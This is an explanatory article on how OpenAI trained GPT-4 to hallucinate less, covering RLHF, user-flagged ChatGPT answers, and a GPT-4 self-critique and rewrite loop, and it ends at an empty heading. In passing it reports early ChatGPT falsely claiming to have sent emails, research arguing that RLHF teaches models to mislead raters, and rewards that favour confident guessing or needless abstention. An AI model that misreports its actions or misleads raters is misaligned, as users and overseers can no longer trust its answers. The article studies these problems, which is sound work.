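# How OpenAI trained GPT-4 against hallucination before its launch

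## What hallucination means here, and how GPT-4 was post-trained

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Like its predecessors, it sometimes hallucinated, meaning that it made statements that were false or had no basis in the document a user had given it to work from. In the months before the release, OpenAI trained it in two ways to hallucinate less. To reduce false claims about the world, OpenAI used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong, along with paid labellers' judgments of which answers were better. For cases where the model had to stick to a given text but added to it, GPT-4 produced the training data itself by listing the fabrications in its own answers, rewriting the answers and checking them again.

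The main public account of this work is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which is mostly about capabilities. The system card describes the hallucination training in less than a page. On internal evaluations, the released model scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest model in the GPT-3.5 family, which was then behind ChatGPT, at avoiding false claims about the world. It scored 29 points higher at avoiding additions to a supplied text.

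### Two kinds of hallucination

OpenAI took its general definition from earlier research, in which hallucination is content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". The definition doesn't specify which sources count, and OpenAI gave separate names to two types of hallucination.

An *open-domain hallucination* is a false statement about the world that the model makes confidently and without reference to any supplied text. For example, a chatbot hallucinates if a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and it answers 1936 with no hint of doubt, because the bridge opened in 1932. A model that replies "I don't know" (an abstention) has not hallucinated. The definition requires confidence, so on a literal reading, a model that offers 1936 as a guess and tells the user to look it up has not hallucinated either.

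A *closed-domain hallucination* is any information in an answer that a supplied text does not contain, when the model was told to use only that text. OpenAI's own example is a summary of an article that includes something absent from the article. Suppose a user pastes in a news story about repainting the same bridge and asks for a summary that uses only the story. If the story never mentions when the bridge opened but the summary begins "The bridge, which opened in 1932", the date is a closed-domain hallucination even though it is correct. If the story misprints the year as 1923 and the summary repeats it, the summary contains a falsehood but no closed-domain hallucination, because the year came from the story.

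This can look pedantic when the summary is about a bridge, but less so when it is of a contract or a patient's notes. People read such a summary to find out what the document contains, and a true addition misleads them about that just as a false one would.

OpenAI had drawn much the same line about a year earlier, in its guidelines for the labellers who rated InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reprints an excerpt. Under truthfulness, the guidelines warn against made-up details in tasks such as summarisation and, as a separate item, against clearly false information about the world, such as a claim that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. Under helpfulness, they say that a polite reply to somebody's email should not invent the excuse that the writer is busy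 this weekend but free the next, whereas an "email to Socrates" can make up whatever context it needs. So an invented detail is a hallucination only where the task rules out invention.

"Hallucination" had no settled meaning in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues used it only for the closed-domain kind, so their figures below cover only that kind. OpenAI also had reservations about the word because it may encourage people to think of the model as a mind that sees things.

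### From next-word prediction to an assistant

GPT-4 was first pre-trained to predict the next word over a very large body of text. The text was a mix of public data, such as internet pages, and data that OpenAI licensed, and most of it dated from before September 2021. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text rather than answering requests. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. Post-training is all the training after pre-training, and it is meant to shape how the model answers.

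Citing competition and safety, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, how it built the datasets or how it trained the model, except that it used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a model trains to produce answers that a second model scores highly. OpenAI did say that it based its method on the one Ouyang and colleagues described for InstructGPT, so the details below come from their paper. The paper's numbers are for GPT-3 models, and OpenAI may have used quite different amounts for GPT-4.

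In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, human trainers demonstrate how a good assistant would answer by writing responses to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The result is called the supervised model. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 training prompts, some from OpenAI's customers but most from the labellers, a team of about 40 contractors.

Next, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and the trainers rank them from best to worst. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, over about 33,000 training prompts. Each ranking gives a set of comparison pairs, and each pair is two of the answers with a label for the better one. Four ranked answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so one person's reading produces a lot of data.

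These pairs train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. Once trained, the model can score answers that no human has looked at. It predicts which answers labellers will prefer, and labellers don't always agree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers from outside their training group about 70% of the time. Truth affects the score only as far as labellers notice it and care about it, so a false answer that they tend to like will score well.

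The last stage is reinforcement learning. The supervised model writes answers to a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, without human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model in limited steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model may drift towards answers that score well without being better, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score as the model moved away from the supervised version. They also mixed in some of the original pre-training text, because RLHF had otherwise made the models worse at standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Developers can then collect new rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the scoring and reinforcement steps.

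OpenAI included the comparisons it collected to reduce hallucination, whether from labellers or from GPT-4's checks on its own answers, in the reward model's training data. These comparisons affected GPT-4 only indirectly, through the reward model's scores during PPO. To teach GPT-4 when to refuse a request, OpenAI also used a GPT-4 classifier during PPO, which graded answers against a written rubric and provided an additional reward. OpenAI described no such extra reward for hallucination.

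### Two versions and a calendar

OpenAI compared two versions of the model. GPT-4-early had been tuned to follow instructions, so it was no longer a pure next-word predictor, but it had few safety measures. GPT-4-launch was the version OpenAI released, after the further training that the system card describes. OpenAI left the raw pre-trained model out of the comparison because the outside experts who probed GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour found it hard to use. The differences between GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch reflect all the later safety work, including the hallucination data. Much of that work concerned harmful requests and the opposite fault of refusing harmless ones.

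OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, evidently meaning pre-training, since tuning continued until the release. That same month it began recruiting the outside experts, who eventually numbered more than 50. It opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. On 10 March 2023 OpenAI ran its internal adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch, and it released the model four days later. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the release.

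ChatGPT opened about three months after GPT-4's pre-training had ended, so its users' complaints about wrong answers could only influence GPT-4 through post-training. OpenAI had less than four months of these complaints to work with before GPT-4's launch, and they were about answers from GPT-3.5 models, whose mistakes may differ from GPT-4's.

### What RLHF had done for InstructGPT

By the time it worked on GPT-4, OpenAI had measured how ordinary RLHF affects closed-domain hallucination in smaller models. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts whose answers should have drawn only on the input, such as summaries and questions about a passage, and had labellers mark whether each answer contained made-up information. GPT-3 hallucinated on 41% of these prompts and InstructGPT on 21%. The paper shows the result for the supervised model, the stage between the two, only in a chart, without a printed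 number.

OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models in January 2022, two months before the paper, on a web page titled *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. OpenAI wrote there that the models make up facts less often than GPT-3. A copy of the page on a personal website has a results table with all three stages. The copy is a weaker source than the paper, but it is the one with a figure for the supervised model.

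| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucination, Ouyang and colleagues (lower is better) | 41% | no printed figure | 21% |
| Closed-domain hallucination, copy of OpenAI's page (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA, copy of OpenAI's page (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

On these numbers, the RLHF model hallucinated more than the supervised one, at 17.2% against 7.8%, though still well below GPT-3's rate. The two figures for InstructGPT, 17.2% and 21%, disagree, and neither document explains why. The paper pools three model sizes for these rates and the web page may not have done so, but then the GPT-3 figures should differ too, and they match. Both InstructGPT figures are higher than the supervised model's. The rates probably rest on only a few hundred prompts per model, since labellers classed about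 12% of the 3,196 test prompts as closed-domain.

The last row of the table shows the opposite trend. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, so it is the closest test here of open-domain hallucination. The supervised model did no better on it than GPT-3, while the RLHF model scored about twice as high. RLHF therefore reduced one kind of hallucination while increasing the other.

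Ouyang and colleagues did not test why, but two features of their data fit the pattern. When collecting training comparisons, they told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness, and they reversed the order only for the final evaluations. A summary with a useful extra fact could therefore have beaten a stricter one, and the reward model would have learned that preference. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens (roughly 30 words) for contractor-written prompts, and a model that imitates very short answers has little room to add anything. Both explanations are guesses about models much weaker than GPT-4, and OpenAI did not cite this result as its reason for building a separate procedure for closed-domain hallucination. Still, the result is a reason not to expect general human preferences to solve the problem alone.

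### Why the two kinds need different data

When the prompt supplies a text, a checker can check the answer against that text. To catch the "1932" in the summary of the repainting story, the checker only has to compare the summary with the story line by line, without knowing anything about Sydney. A labeller can do this, and so can a language model that reads well enough, which allowed OpenAI to have GPT-4 generate its own before-and-after pairs. OpenAI measured closed-domain hallucination in a similar way, using both GPT-4 and people as judges.

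Nothing in the exchange about the bridge's opening year settles whether 1936 is right. If GPT-4 had to check its own answer, it would mostly draw on the same training that produced the error. OpenAI conceded that the model can be confidently wrong and does not take care to double-check when a mistake is likely. For most events after September 2021, GPT-4 had nothing to check against. The correction has to come from a user who knows better or a labeller who looks the matter up, and sometimes nobody supplies it. When OpenAI collected flagged answers to build its open-domain evaluation, it reviewed them and wrote a factual counterpart only "where it was possible to do so".

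## Open questions: user flags and human comparisons

The system card has one sentence on how OpenAI trained GPT-4 against false claims about the world. OpenAI collected real ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, gathered additional labelled comparisons, and trained its reward models on them.

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, it asked users to flag problematic answers through the chatbot's interface and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its paid services (OpenAI, 2022). All the flagging, labelling and training therefore had to fit into the short time between that launch and GPT-4's release.

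A user flag cannot train a reward model by itself, because it marks one answer as bad, while the model needs a second answer to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. To train ChatGPT, OpenAI randomly selected chatbot messages from conversations with its trainers, sampled several alternatives, and had the trainers rank them. It could have used the same method on flagged messages to produce comparison pairs. OpenAI probably did something like this, but it did not explain how the flagged answers and the comparisons were connected, and they may have been two separate collections.

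OpenAI also did not disclose:

- how many flags it collected and used, or on what topics
- who, if anyone, confirmed that a flagged answer was wrong before it went into training (OpenAI mentions a review only for the flagged answers in its evaluation)
- whether GPT-4 or an older model wrote the alternative answers
- whether labellers could search the web or consult other sources
- how labellers were supposed to rank "I don't know" against a wrong answer, or against a right answer full of hedges
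- how many comparison pairs came out of this, and what share of the reward model's data they made up

Some of these gaps matter a lot. If labellers could not look anything up, or if they ranked "I don't know" below a plausible guess, the data would have trained GPT-4 to guess.

### Why the problem is hard

OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT gives three reasons why it is difficult to stop the chatbot from writing plausible but wrong answers.

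Reinforcement learning has "no source of truth" for ChatGPT's factual claims. When a program learns chess this way, the rules settle who won, but when ChatGPT claims that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1936, only the reward model judges the claim, and nothing in the process checks the date. The reward model also makes mistakes about unfamiliar facts. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) argues that these mistakes do the most harm when the reward model overrates a false answer.

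Training a model to be more careful also makes it decline questions that it could have answered correctly. OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off to MIT Technology Review (2022). A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper that OpenAI hosts, treats such a model as an exception to its main result that pre-training would lead a model to make errors even if the training text contained none.

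The remaining reason, OpenAI wrote, is that supervised training misleads the model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows", whereas the demonstrations reflect what the person who wrote them knows. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, expanded on this point in a talk in April 2023.

### How correct demonstrations can teach guessing

Schulman asked his audience to think of a pre-trained model as containing a store of facts, and of fine-tuning as teaching it what to do with them. The Decoder, a news site that reported on the talk, gives two of his examples. If a demonstration answers "sci-fi" when asked for the genre of Star Wars, the model already has that fact from pre-training, so it only learns to give the answer when asked. If another demonstration answers "Solo" when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model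 lacks that fact, the demonstration is correct but trains the model to produce a title that it has no basis for. The person who wrote it cannot avoid this, since they don't know which facts the model has.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), a post that restates and extends Schulman's argument, Goldberg describes two possible outcomes of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may simply memorise the answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions, or it may generalise and learn to answer whether or not it knows. Goldberg also considered models trained to copy GPT's answers. Such a model would learn to make things up where GPT knew more than it did, and might learn to abstain where it knew more than GPT.

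By Schulman's argument, training the model to reproduce human-written corrections of flagged answers would give it some of the worst demonstrations, because users tend to flag answers to questions on which the model is most likely to lack the fact. The corrections might fix the date of one bridge while encouraging the model to invent dates for others. OpenAI did not give this as its reason for using the flagged data to train the reward model, though the argument would justify the choice.

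Some commenters on Goldberg's post thought the argument holds only if fine-tuning leaves the model's stored facts untouched, as it might if it changed only the last few layers of the network. If training adjusts the whole network, the model may just learn "Solo" as another fact. Goldberg's distinction between memorising and generalising partly answers this, but how much of each happens is an empirical question, which researchers have since tested by fine-tuning models on facts new to them.

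Another commenter pointed to InstructGPT, whose supervised version hallucinated less than the RLHF version. That result covers only closed-domain tasks, while Goldberg had limited the argument to questions the model must answer from its own knowledge. The RLHF version scored better on TruthfulQA, but this fits Schulman's view only loosely, because his argument is about facts the model lacks and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions.

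### When answering pays

Schulman proposed using demonstrations to show the model how to express doubt, question a false premise or admit a mistake, and then reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Goldberg explained that the demonstrations have to come first because trainers can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it.

A model can learn some of its limits from a few examples. Schulman later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, and that about 30 examples largely fixed this. But ChatGPT could not send emails for anyone, so the same correction always applied, whereas its knowledge of facts such as when a bridge opened varies from one bridge to another.

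For that, the rewards have to make guessing a bad bet. Goldberg suggested very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for incorrect answers, and warned that this is hard to get right. The post has no numbers, so the following are only an illustration. A confident right answer earns 1 point and a hedged right answer 0.5. An abstention earns 0. A hedged wrong answer loses 1 point and a confident wrong answer loses 3. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected rewards are:

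- confident answer: *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3
- hedged answer: 0.5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 1
- abstention: 0

A confident answer therefore beats abstaining when *p* is above 75%. If the model can also hedge, its best choice is to abstain when *p* is below about 67%, hedge when *p* is between about 67% and 80%, and answer confidently when *p* is above 80%.

| Chance of being right | Confident answer | Hedged answer | Abstention | Best choice |
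|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.8 | −0.55 | 0 | Abstain |
| 60% | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | Abstain |
| 70% | −0.2 | +0.05 | 0 | Hedge |
| 80% | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | Hedge or answer plainly |
| 90% | +0.6 | +0.35 | 0 | Answer plainly |

More generally, if a right answer earns *R*, an abstention *A* and a wrong answer *W*, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is greater than (*A* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*). If wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess, like a student in an exam with no negative marking.

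This avoids the problem with demonstrations because a grader only has to mark each answer right or wrong, without finding out what the model has learned. If the model guesses on a type of question and is right three times in ten, those guesses average −1.8 points, and training makes them rarer. The model still needs some internal signal that separates these questions from the ones it can answer. Schulman thought that language models have one, at least for simple questions. OpenAI found that pre-trained GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions generally matched how often it was right, although the match was worse after post-training.

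With the rewards in the table, the model should abstain from questions it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. Over 100 such questions, abstaining avoids about 40 wrong answers and gives up about 60 right ones. That may be sensible for questions about drug doses but irritating for film trivia.

*TruthRL*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses broadly similar rewards. It rewards correct answers, penalises false ones and accepts "I don't know" when the model is uncertain. This reduced wrong answers on several question-answering benchmarks, but most questions people ask ChatGPT don't come with an answer key as benchmark questions do.

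### What labellers' rankings leave out

At the time of Schulman's talk, OpenAI relied on reward models trained on rankings rather than on points like these. Schulman said that such a model predicts which of two answers is better but gives no effective signal of how much better. A labeller can correctly rank "1932" above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above "1936", but the ranking doesn't include the heavy penalty for answering "1936".

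The reward model still has to turn the rankings into scores. In the method that Ouyang and colleagues described for InstructGPT, the gap between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. Suppose 90% of labellers prefer the right answer to an abstention, and 90% prefer an abstention to the wrong answer. The two gaps are then equal, and a confident answer has a higher expected score than an abstention when its chance of being right is above 50%, instead of 75%. To restore the 75% threshold, the second gap would have to be three times the first. This would happen if about 73% preferred the right answer to the abstention and 95% preferred the abstention to the wrong answer. So the threshold depends on how often labellers agree, which may have little to do with how much damage an error does.

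The incentive to guess grows when labellers can't tell that an answer is wrong. Suppose, with the points above, that labellers score half of the confident wrong answers as right. A confident wrong answer then earns −1 on average instead of −3, and the threshold for guessing drops from 75% to 50%. If they score three out of four as right, the average is 0, and a confident guess is never worse than an abstention.

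Schulman said OpenAI's own process has this problem, since labellers may lack the information they need to verify a statement. He said that RLHF relies on human approval, meaning "what's convincing, what sounds right". *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023) describes the whole method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

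Long answers are harder to label. According to Schulman, answers are rarely completely wrong and more often mix correct and incorrect material, with perhaps one error in 100 lines of code, but labellers rank each answer as a whole. OpenAI had also noticed that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, so an answer with an extra false detail could win because of its length.

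Some researchers go further and argue that RLHF can unintentionally train models to mislead the people who rate them. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a review of the code behind that claim, suggests that major bugs may account for a significant part of the findings. The arithmetic above assumes only that labellers miss errors, so it holds whether or not models learn to mislead them.

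### Choosing prompts and labellers

Anyone who wants to train a model this way has to decide which prompts to use, what to ask people to do with them, and what to let those people look up.

Flagged prompts are useful because each one probably points to an error, whereas labellers who read a random sample of conversations will spend most of their time on answers that are fine. The main weakness of flags is that users report only the errors they notice. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers, half about things the users know well, such as their own town, and half about things they don't. If users flag 20% of the first half and 2% of the second, the developer receives 100 flags of the first kind and 10 of the second. About nine in ten of the training prompts would then cover errors that people can already catch.

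A drop in user flags could mean that a model makes fewer mistakes or that its mistakes are harder to spot. OpenAI warned that people may use GPT-4 in fields where they lack expertise, which makes mistakes hard to identify, and that users challenge a model less as they come to trust it. It also found GPT-4's mistakes more convincing than those of earlier models, partly because they could appear among accurate details. Users can flag true statements that they don't believe, so it matters whether anybody checked the flags.

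A reward model trained only on flagged answers might learn that abstaining is always better, because nearly all of those answers are wrong and "I don't know" should rank above them. GPT-4 would then decline questions it could answer. Developers also need prompts that the model answered correctly, to provide comparisons in which a confident right answer beats an abstention. OpenAI's "additional" comparisons may have included such prompts.

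Sampled prompts avoid both distortions if the sample is large enough, but the labellers then have to find the errors without a user's hint. If they write corrections, Schulman's objection to demonstrations applies. Comparisons avoid that objection but can only rank the answers the model produced. If those are 1936 and 1928, and both are wrong, the labeller has to prefer one of them unless allowed to reject both.

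Labellers who can't search work quickly, but they reward answers that sound right, including wrong ones. Letting them search removes many of these mistakes but takes longer, and it still leaves questions that no web page settles. Answers that cite sources are easier to check. OpenAI was working on a model called WebGPT that could look up information and cite its sources, and Schulman told MIT Technology Review at ChatGPT's launch that the chatbot might gain this ability within months.

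### User flags in 2026

OpenAI still collects flagged conversations and uses them at least for testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card for new versions of the models behind ChatGPT, describes a test set called "User Flagged Failures", made up of anonymised conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. A language model with web access, rather than a human labeller, checks the new models' answers for false claims. OpenAI reports how many claims contain an error and how many answers contain at least one, but cautions that the prompts are deliberately hard, so the results don't show how often the models err in ordinary use.

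The card lists user-provided information among OpenAI's general training data sources but does not specify whether this includes flagged conversations. It is therefore unclear whether user flags are still used to train reward models, as they were for GPT-4.

User flags may show only the errors users notice, but the card allows a rough check on this. OpenAI ran the same test on a second set of prompts, chosen to represent fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations whether or not anyone had complained. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on both sets, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna roughly 30% fewer. If the new models had improved mainly on the errors users notice, the gain should have been smaller on the second set. However, the automated grader may also miss some kinds of error, which would affect both sets.

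## Supplied texts: GPT-4 lists, rewrites and rechecks

OpenAI did not need users' complaints to find closed-domain hallucinations, because GPT-4 could check its own answers against the supplied text. OpenAI published the procedure as a short numbered list, in which GPT-4 does four jobs one after another:

1. GPT-4 receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the answer, with an instruction to list all the hallucinations in the answer. If it finds none, the next instruction is to "continue".
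3. GPT-4 receives the prompt, the answer and the list, with an instruction to rewrite the answer without the hallucinations.
4. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the rewrite, again with an instruction to list all the hallucinations. If it finds none, OpenAI keeps the original answer and the rewrite as a comparison pair. If it finds some, the instruction is to "repeat up to 5x".

OpenAI then mixed these pairs, in which the rewrite counts as the better answer, into the reward model's training data alongside the human comparisons.

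When GPT-4 rechecks a rewritten answer for hallucinations, its input is only the prompt and the rewrite, without the original answer or the earlier list of hallucinations. It may therefore flag a sentence that it passed the first time.

### Gaps in the description

The list reads like notes for a computer program, and two of its instructions are ambiguous.

In everyday English, "continue" would mean going on to the rewrite, but in many programming languages it means skipping to the next item, which here would be the next prompt. The programming sense is more plausible because the rewriting step needs a list of hallucinations, and here the list would be empty. OpenAI also describes the finished pairs as an original response with hallucinations and a new response without them, so a clean answer could not be the original in a pair. In the everyday sense, GPT-4 would rewrite a clean answer, and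 OpenAI would store both versions with an arbitrary label that the second is better.

If this reading is right, every pair comes from a prompt where GPT-4 found an error in the response, so the pairs cover only errors that GPT-4 notices. User flags were similarly limited to errors that users notice.

"Repeat" is vaguer, because OpenAI doesn't specify which step to go back to. GPT-4 could write a new answer, try again to rewrite the first answer, or rewrite the rewrite. The last option is the most plausible, because the recheck has just listed what is still wrong with the rewrite, and the rewriting step takes such a list as its input. It is also unclear whether "5x" includes the first round, so the maximum could be five or six rewrites. If the last one still failed, OpenAI presumably threw the case away. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these readings.

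OpenAI did not publish the wording of its instructions to GPT-4 either. The wording matters most for the listing step. OpenAI's definition of a closed-domain hallucination covers true information that isn't in the supplied text, but a model told to "list all hallucinations" might look only for falsehoods unless the instruction includes that definition.

The system card also omits the number of pairs, the source of the prompts, and the version of GPT-4 that did the work, which was probably one that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. For its work on refusals, OpenAI did name its prompt sources, including ChatGPT and API traffic used with consent, prompts from its adversarial testers, and prompts written by models. The system card doesn't mention people checking the pairs. OpenAI describes the new answers as free of hallucinations "according to GPT-4", which suggests that nobody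 confirmed this pair by pair, though staff may have read samples.

*OpenAI*, a scorecard from the Stanford research centre CRFM of what the company disclosed about GPT-4, gives it zero for disclosing data augmentation, a category that includes adding synthetic data. The stated reason is that OpenAI withheld too much about its datasets for anyone to tell whether it had used augmentation. The zero looks harsh because the system card describes a process for making synthetic data, though outsiders can't tell from the card even roughly how many pairs the process produced.

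### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks for a short summary of this notice, using only the information in it:

> Fernley Parish Council will meet on Tuesday 9 May at 7 pm in the village hall. Councillors will vote on whether to replace the hall's asbestos roof this summer. The hall would close for about six weeks during the work. Residents who wish to speak should email the clerk by noon on Monday 8 May.

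The notice and all the outputs below are invented. They follow the reading in which GPT-4 rewrites its latest rewrite.

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Answer | Fernley Parish Council will vote on 9 May on replacing the village hall's asbestos roof, at a cost of £40,000. The UK has banned asbestos since 1999. The hall would close for about six weeks. |
| List | (1) "at a cost of £40,000": the notice gives no cost. (2) "The UK has banned asbestos since 1999": the notice does not mention a ban. |
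| First rewrite | Fernley Parish Council will vote on 9 May on replacing the village hall's asbestos roof. The council has not yet published the cost. The hall would close for about six weeks. |
| Recheck | (1) "The council has not yet published the cost": the notice does not mention whether the council has published a cost. |
| Second rewrite | Fernley Parish Council will vote on 9 May on replacing the village hall's asbestos roof. The hall would close for about six weeks. |
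| Recheck | No hallucinations. |

OpenAI would then store:

- the prompt, meaning the request and the notice
- as the worse answer, the original summary with the £40,000 and the asbestos ban
- as the better answer, the second rewrite

The reward model receives two summaries and a label, but not the first rewrite or either list, so it gets no explanation of what was wrong with the worse summary.

The £40,000 is invented and could mislead residents about the vote. The sentence about the ban is true, and some residents would find it useful, but it is still an error because it isn't in the notice. A checker that took "hallucination" to mean a falsehood would probably list the £40,000 but not the ban. The pair would then teach the reward model that adding the outside fact is acceptable, or at least wouldn't teach it to penalize the addition.

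Later research, such as *SCOPE* (2025), often distinguishes faithfulness, which means sticking to the supplied text, from factuality, which means agreeing with the real world.

The loop does not check for omissions. Neither summary includes the deadline for emailing the clerk, which is arguably what residents most need to know. If the second rewrite had also dropped the six-week closure, the recheck would still have passed it.

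The same notice could come with a question instead of a request for a summary. If a user asks what the roof will cost and GPT-4 answers £40,000, the natural rewrite is to abstain by saying that the notice doesn't give a cost, which makes a good training pair. But if a user asks when the meeting starts and GPT-4 wrongly replies that the notice doesn't give a time, a checker that looks for added information may find nothing to list. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests for both errors by asking the same question with two versions of a text, which ideally differ only in the key information. A faithful model should answer from the version that has the information and abstain on the other. As OpenAI describes the loop, it would produce many pairs in which an abstention is preferred to an unsupported answer and few, if any, in which a supported answer is preferred to an abstention.

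### Earlier experiments with self-criticism

OpenAI cites no earlier work where it describes the loop, but researchers had tried most of its parts during 2022.

In June of that year, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI models that summarised one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and then criticised the summaries. Labellers wrote training examples for each task: deciding whether a summary had a flaw, describing the flaw, judging whether a description was helpful, and rewriting the summary to fix it. GPT-4's loop divides the work in a similar way. Jan Leike, Long Ouyang and Jonathan Ward co-wrote the paper and later worked on GPT-4's post-training.

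Saunders and colleagues wanted the criticisms to help human judges. Labellers who saw model-written criticisms of a summary found about 50% more faults than they did unaided. When another labeller had deliberately put a hard-to-detect flaw in the summary, labellers found it 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without them. Saunders and colleagues left training a model on these assisted judgments, and rewriting over several rounds, for future work. GPT-4's loop used the second idea, but without a human judge.

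The models also looked for different faults. Most of the criticisms from Saunders and colleagues' model were about something the summary left out. In one example, the summary of a passage about a king in the video game Minecraft placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The criticism was that the summary should mention the video game, and the rewrite added it. GPT-4 had to list only hallucinations, and the easiest way to fix a hallucination is to delete it.

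Saunders and colleagues also found that, in summarisation, their models were better at choosing the stronger of two summaries than at writing criticisms that exposed the weaker one. The gap did not shrink in larger models. This matters for GPT-4's loop because the checker has to put each hallucination into words, and any it fails to list will stay in the text.

Anthropic, another AI company, published a more automated method in December 2022, when OpenAI was already months into its safety work on GPT-4. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model criticised each of its answers according to a written principle, drawn at random from a set of 16, and then rewrote the answer. The researchers had it do this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, whether or not the answer still needed it, and did not recheck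 the rewrites to decide which to keep. They then trained a model to imitate the rewrites.

Comparisons came in a separate stage, in which the newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt and a second model chose the less harmful one. Anthropic used these choices in training its version of a reward model. GPT-4's loop combines the two stages by using the answers before and after rewriting as the comparison, so GPT-4 does not choose between them.

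Bai and colleagues noticed that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewrites were generally less harmful. Such mistakes probably matter more in GPT-4's loop. If a model criticises a rude answer for the wrong reason, the rewrite may still be more polite. But if the checker wrongly flags the six-week closure in the council summary, the rewrite will lose a correct sentence, and the reward model will learn from a pair labelled the wrong way round on that point.

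Anthropic also labeled each comparison with the second model's degree of confidence, so an answer might count as better with a weight of 80% instead of 100%. Bai and colleagues got much better results this way than with all-or-nothing labels. When the second model reasoned step by step before choosing, it became almost certain of every choice, so they limited its confidence to between 40% and 60%. OpenAI mentions no such weighting for GPT-4's pairs. If there was none, a doubtful correction counted as much as an obvious one.

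### Reasons for the design

OpenAI did not explain its choices, but its other training methods and the 2022 experiments suggest reasons for most of them.

OpenAI could have kept only the corrected summaries and trained GPT-4 to imitate them, as Anthropic did with its rewrites. Schulman's objection to demonstrations would not apply, because the notice contains everything the summary needs, so imitation wouldn't teach GPT-4 to state facts it lacks. But a corrected summary has to be paired with the original to show what GPT-4 added. The two are often almost identical, so the additions are the main difference between them.

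Pairs also affect a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, through the reward model. InstructGPT seems to have hallucinated more on closed-domain prompts after RLHF than after supervised training alone. If something similar had happened with GPT-4, better demonstrations would have had limited effect, because reinforcement learning could have undone part of what they taught.

Some later evidence supports using the model's own mistakes as the worse answers. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) disabled parts of two versions of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, to make them produce unfaithful answers, then trained the models to avoid such answers. Each version did better when trained on its own bad answers than on the other's, perhaps because its own were closer to the errors it tends to make. GPT-4's mistakes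 arose in ordinary answers rather than being induced, so they should be at least as representative of the errors it tends to make.

The recheck is necessary because a rewrite can keep the old error or add a new one, as the first rewrite in the council example did. Without the recheck, OpenAI would have stored that rewrite as a clean answer. Saunders and colleagues also checked each rewrite before accepting it, by comparing the model's own estimates of whether the rewrite and the original had flaws. They found that larger models' rewrites improved on the originals, while small models' rewrites had little or no effect.

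Capping the number of rounds saves computation. A pair that passes at the first recheck takes four calls to GPT-4, and each further round adds two, so five rounds take 12. If each rewrite had a 70% chance of passing, two rounds would be enough for 91% of the answers, and the fifth would add less than 1%. Without a cap, the loop would run forever on any answer that never passed, which might happen if the checker kept flagging a sentence that is actually in the notice. Too many rewrites may also make the text worse. Bai and colleagues found that harmlessness scores rose with each revision but helpfulness scores fell.

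OpenAI most likely limited the loop to closed-domain hallucination because, without a supplied text, the checker could easily have missed a wrong date or "corrected" it to another wrong one. Checking is difficult even with a supplied text. *SCOPE* says that faithfulness is hard to annotate and that there is no standard way to determine it. Human labels would have been slow and expensive to collect, which is a good reason to try a model.

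### Why not score the answers directly?

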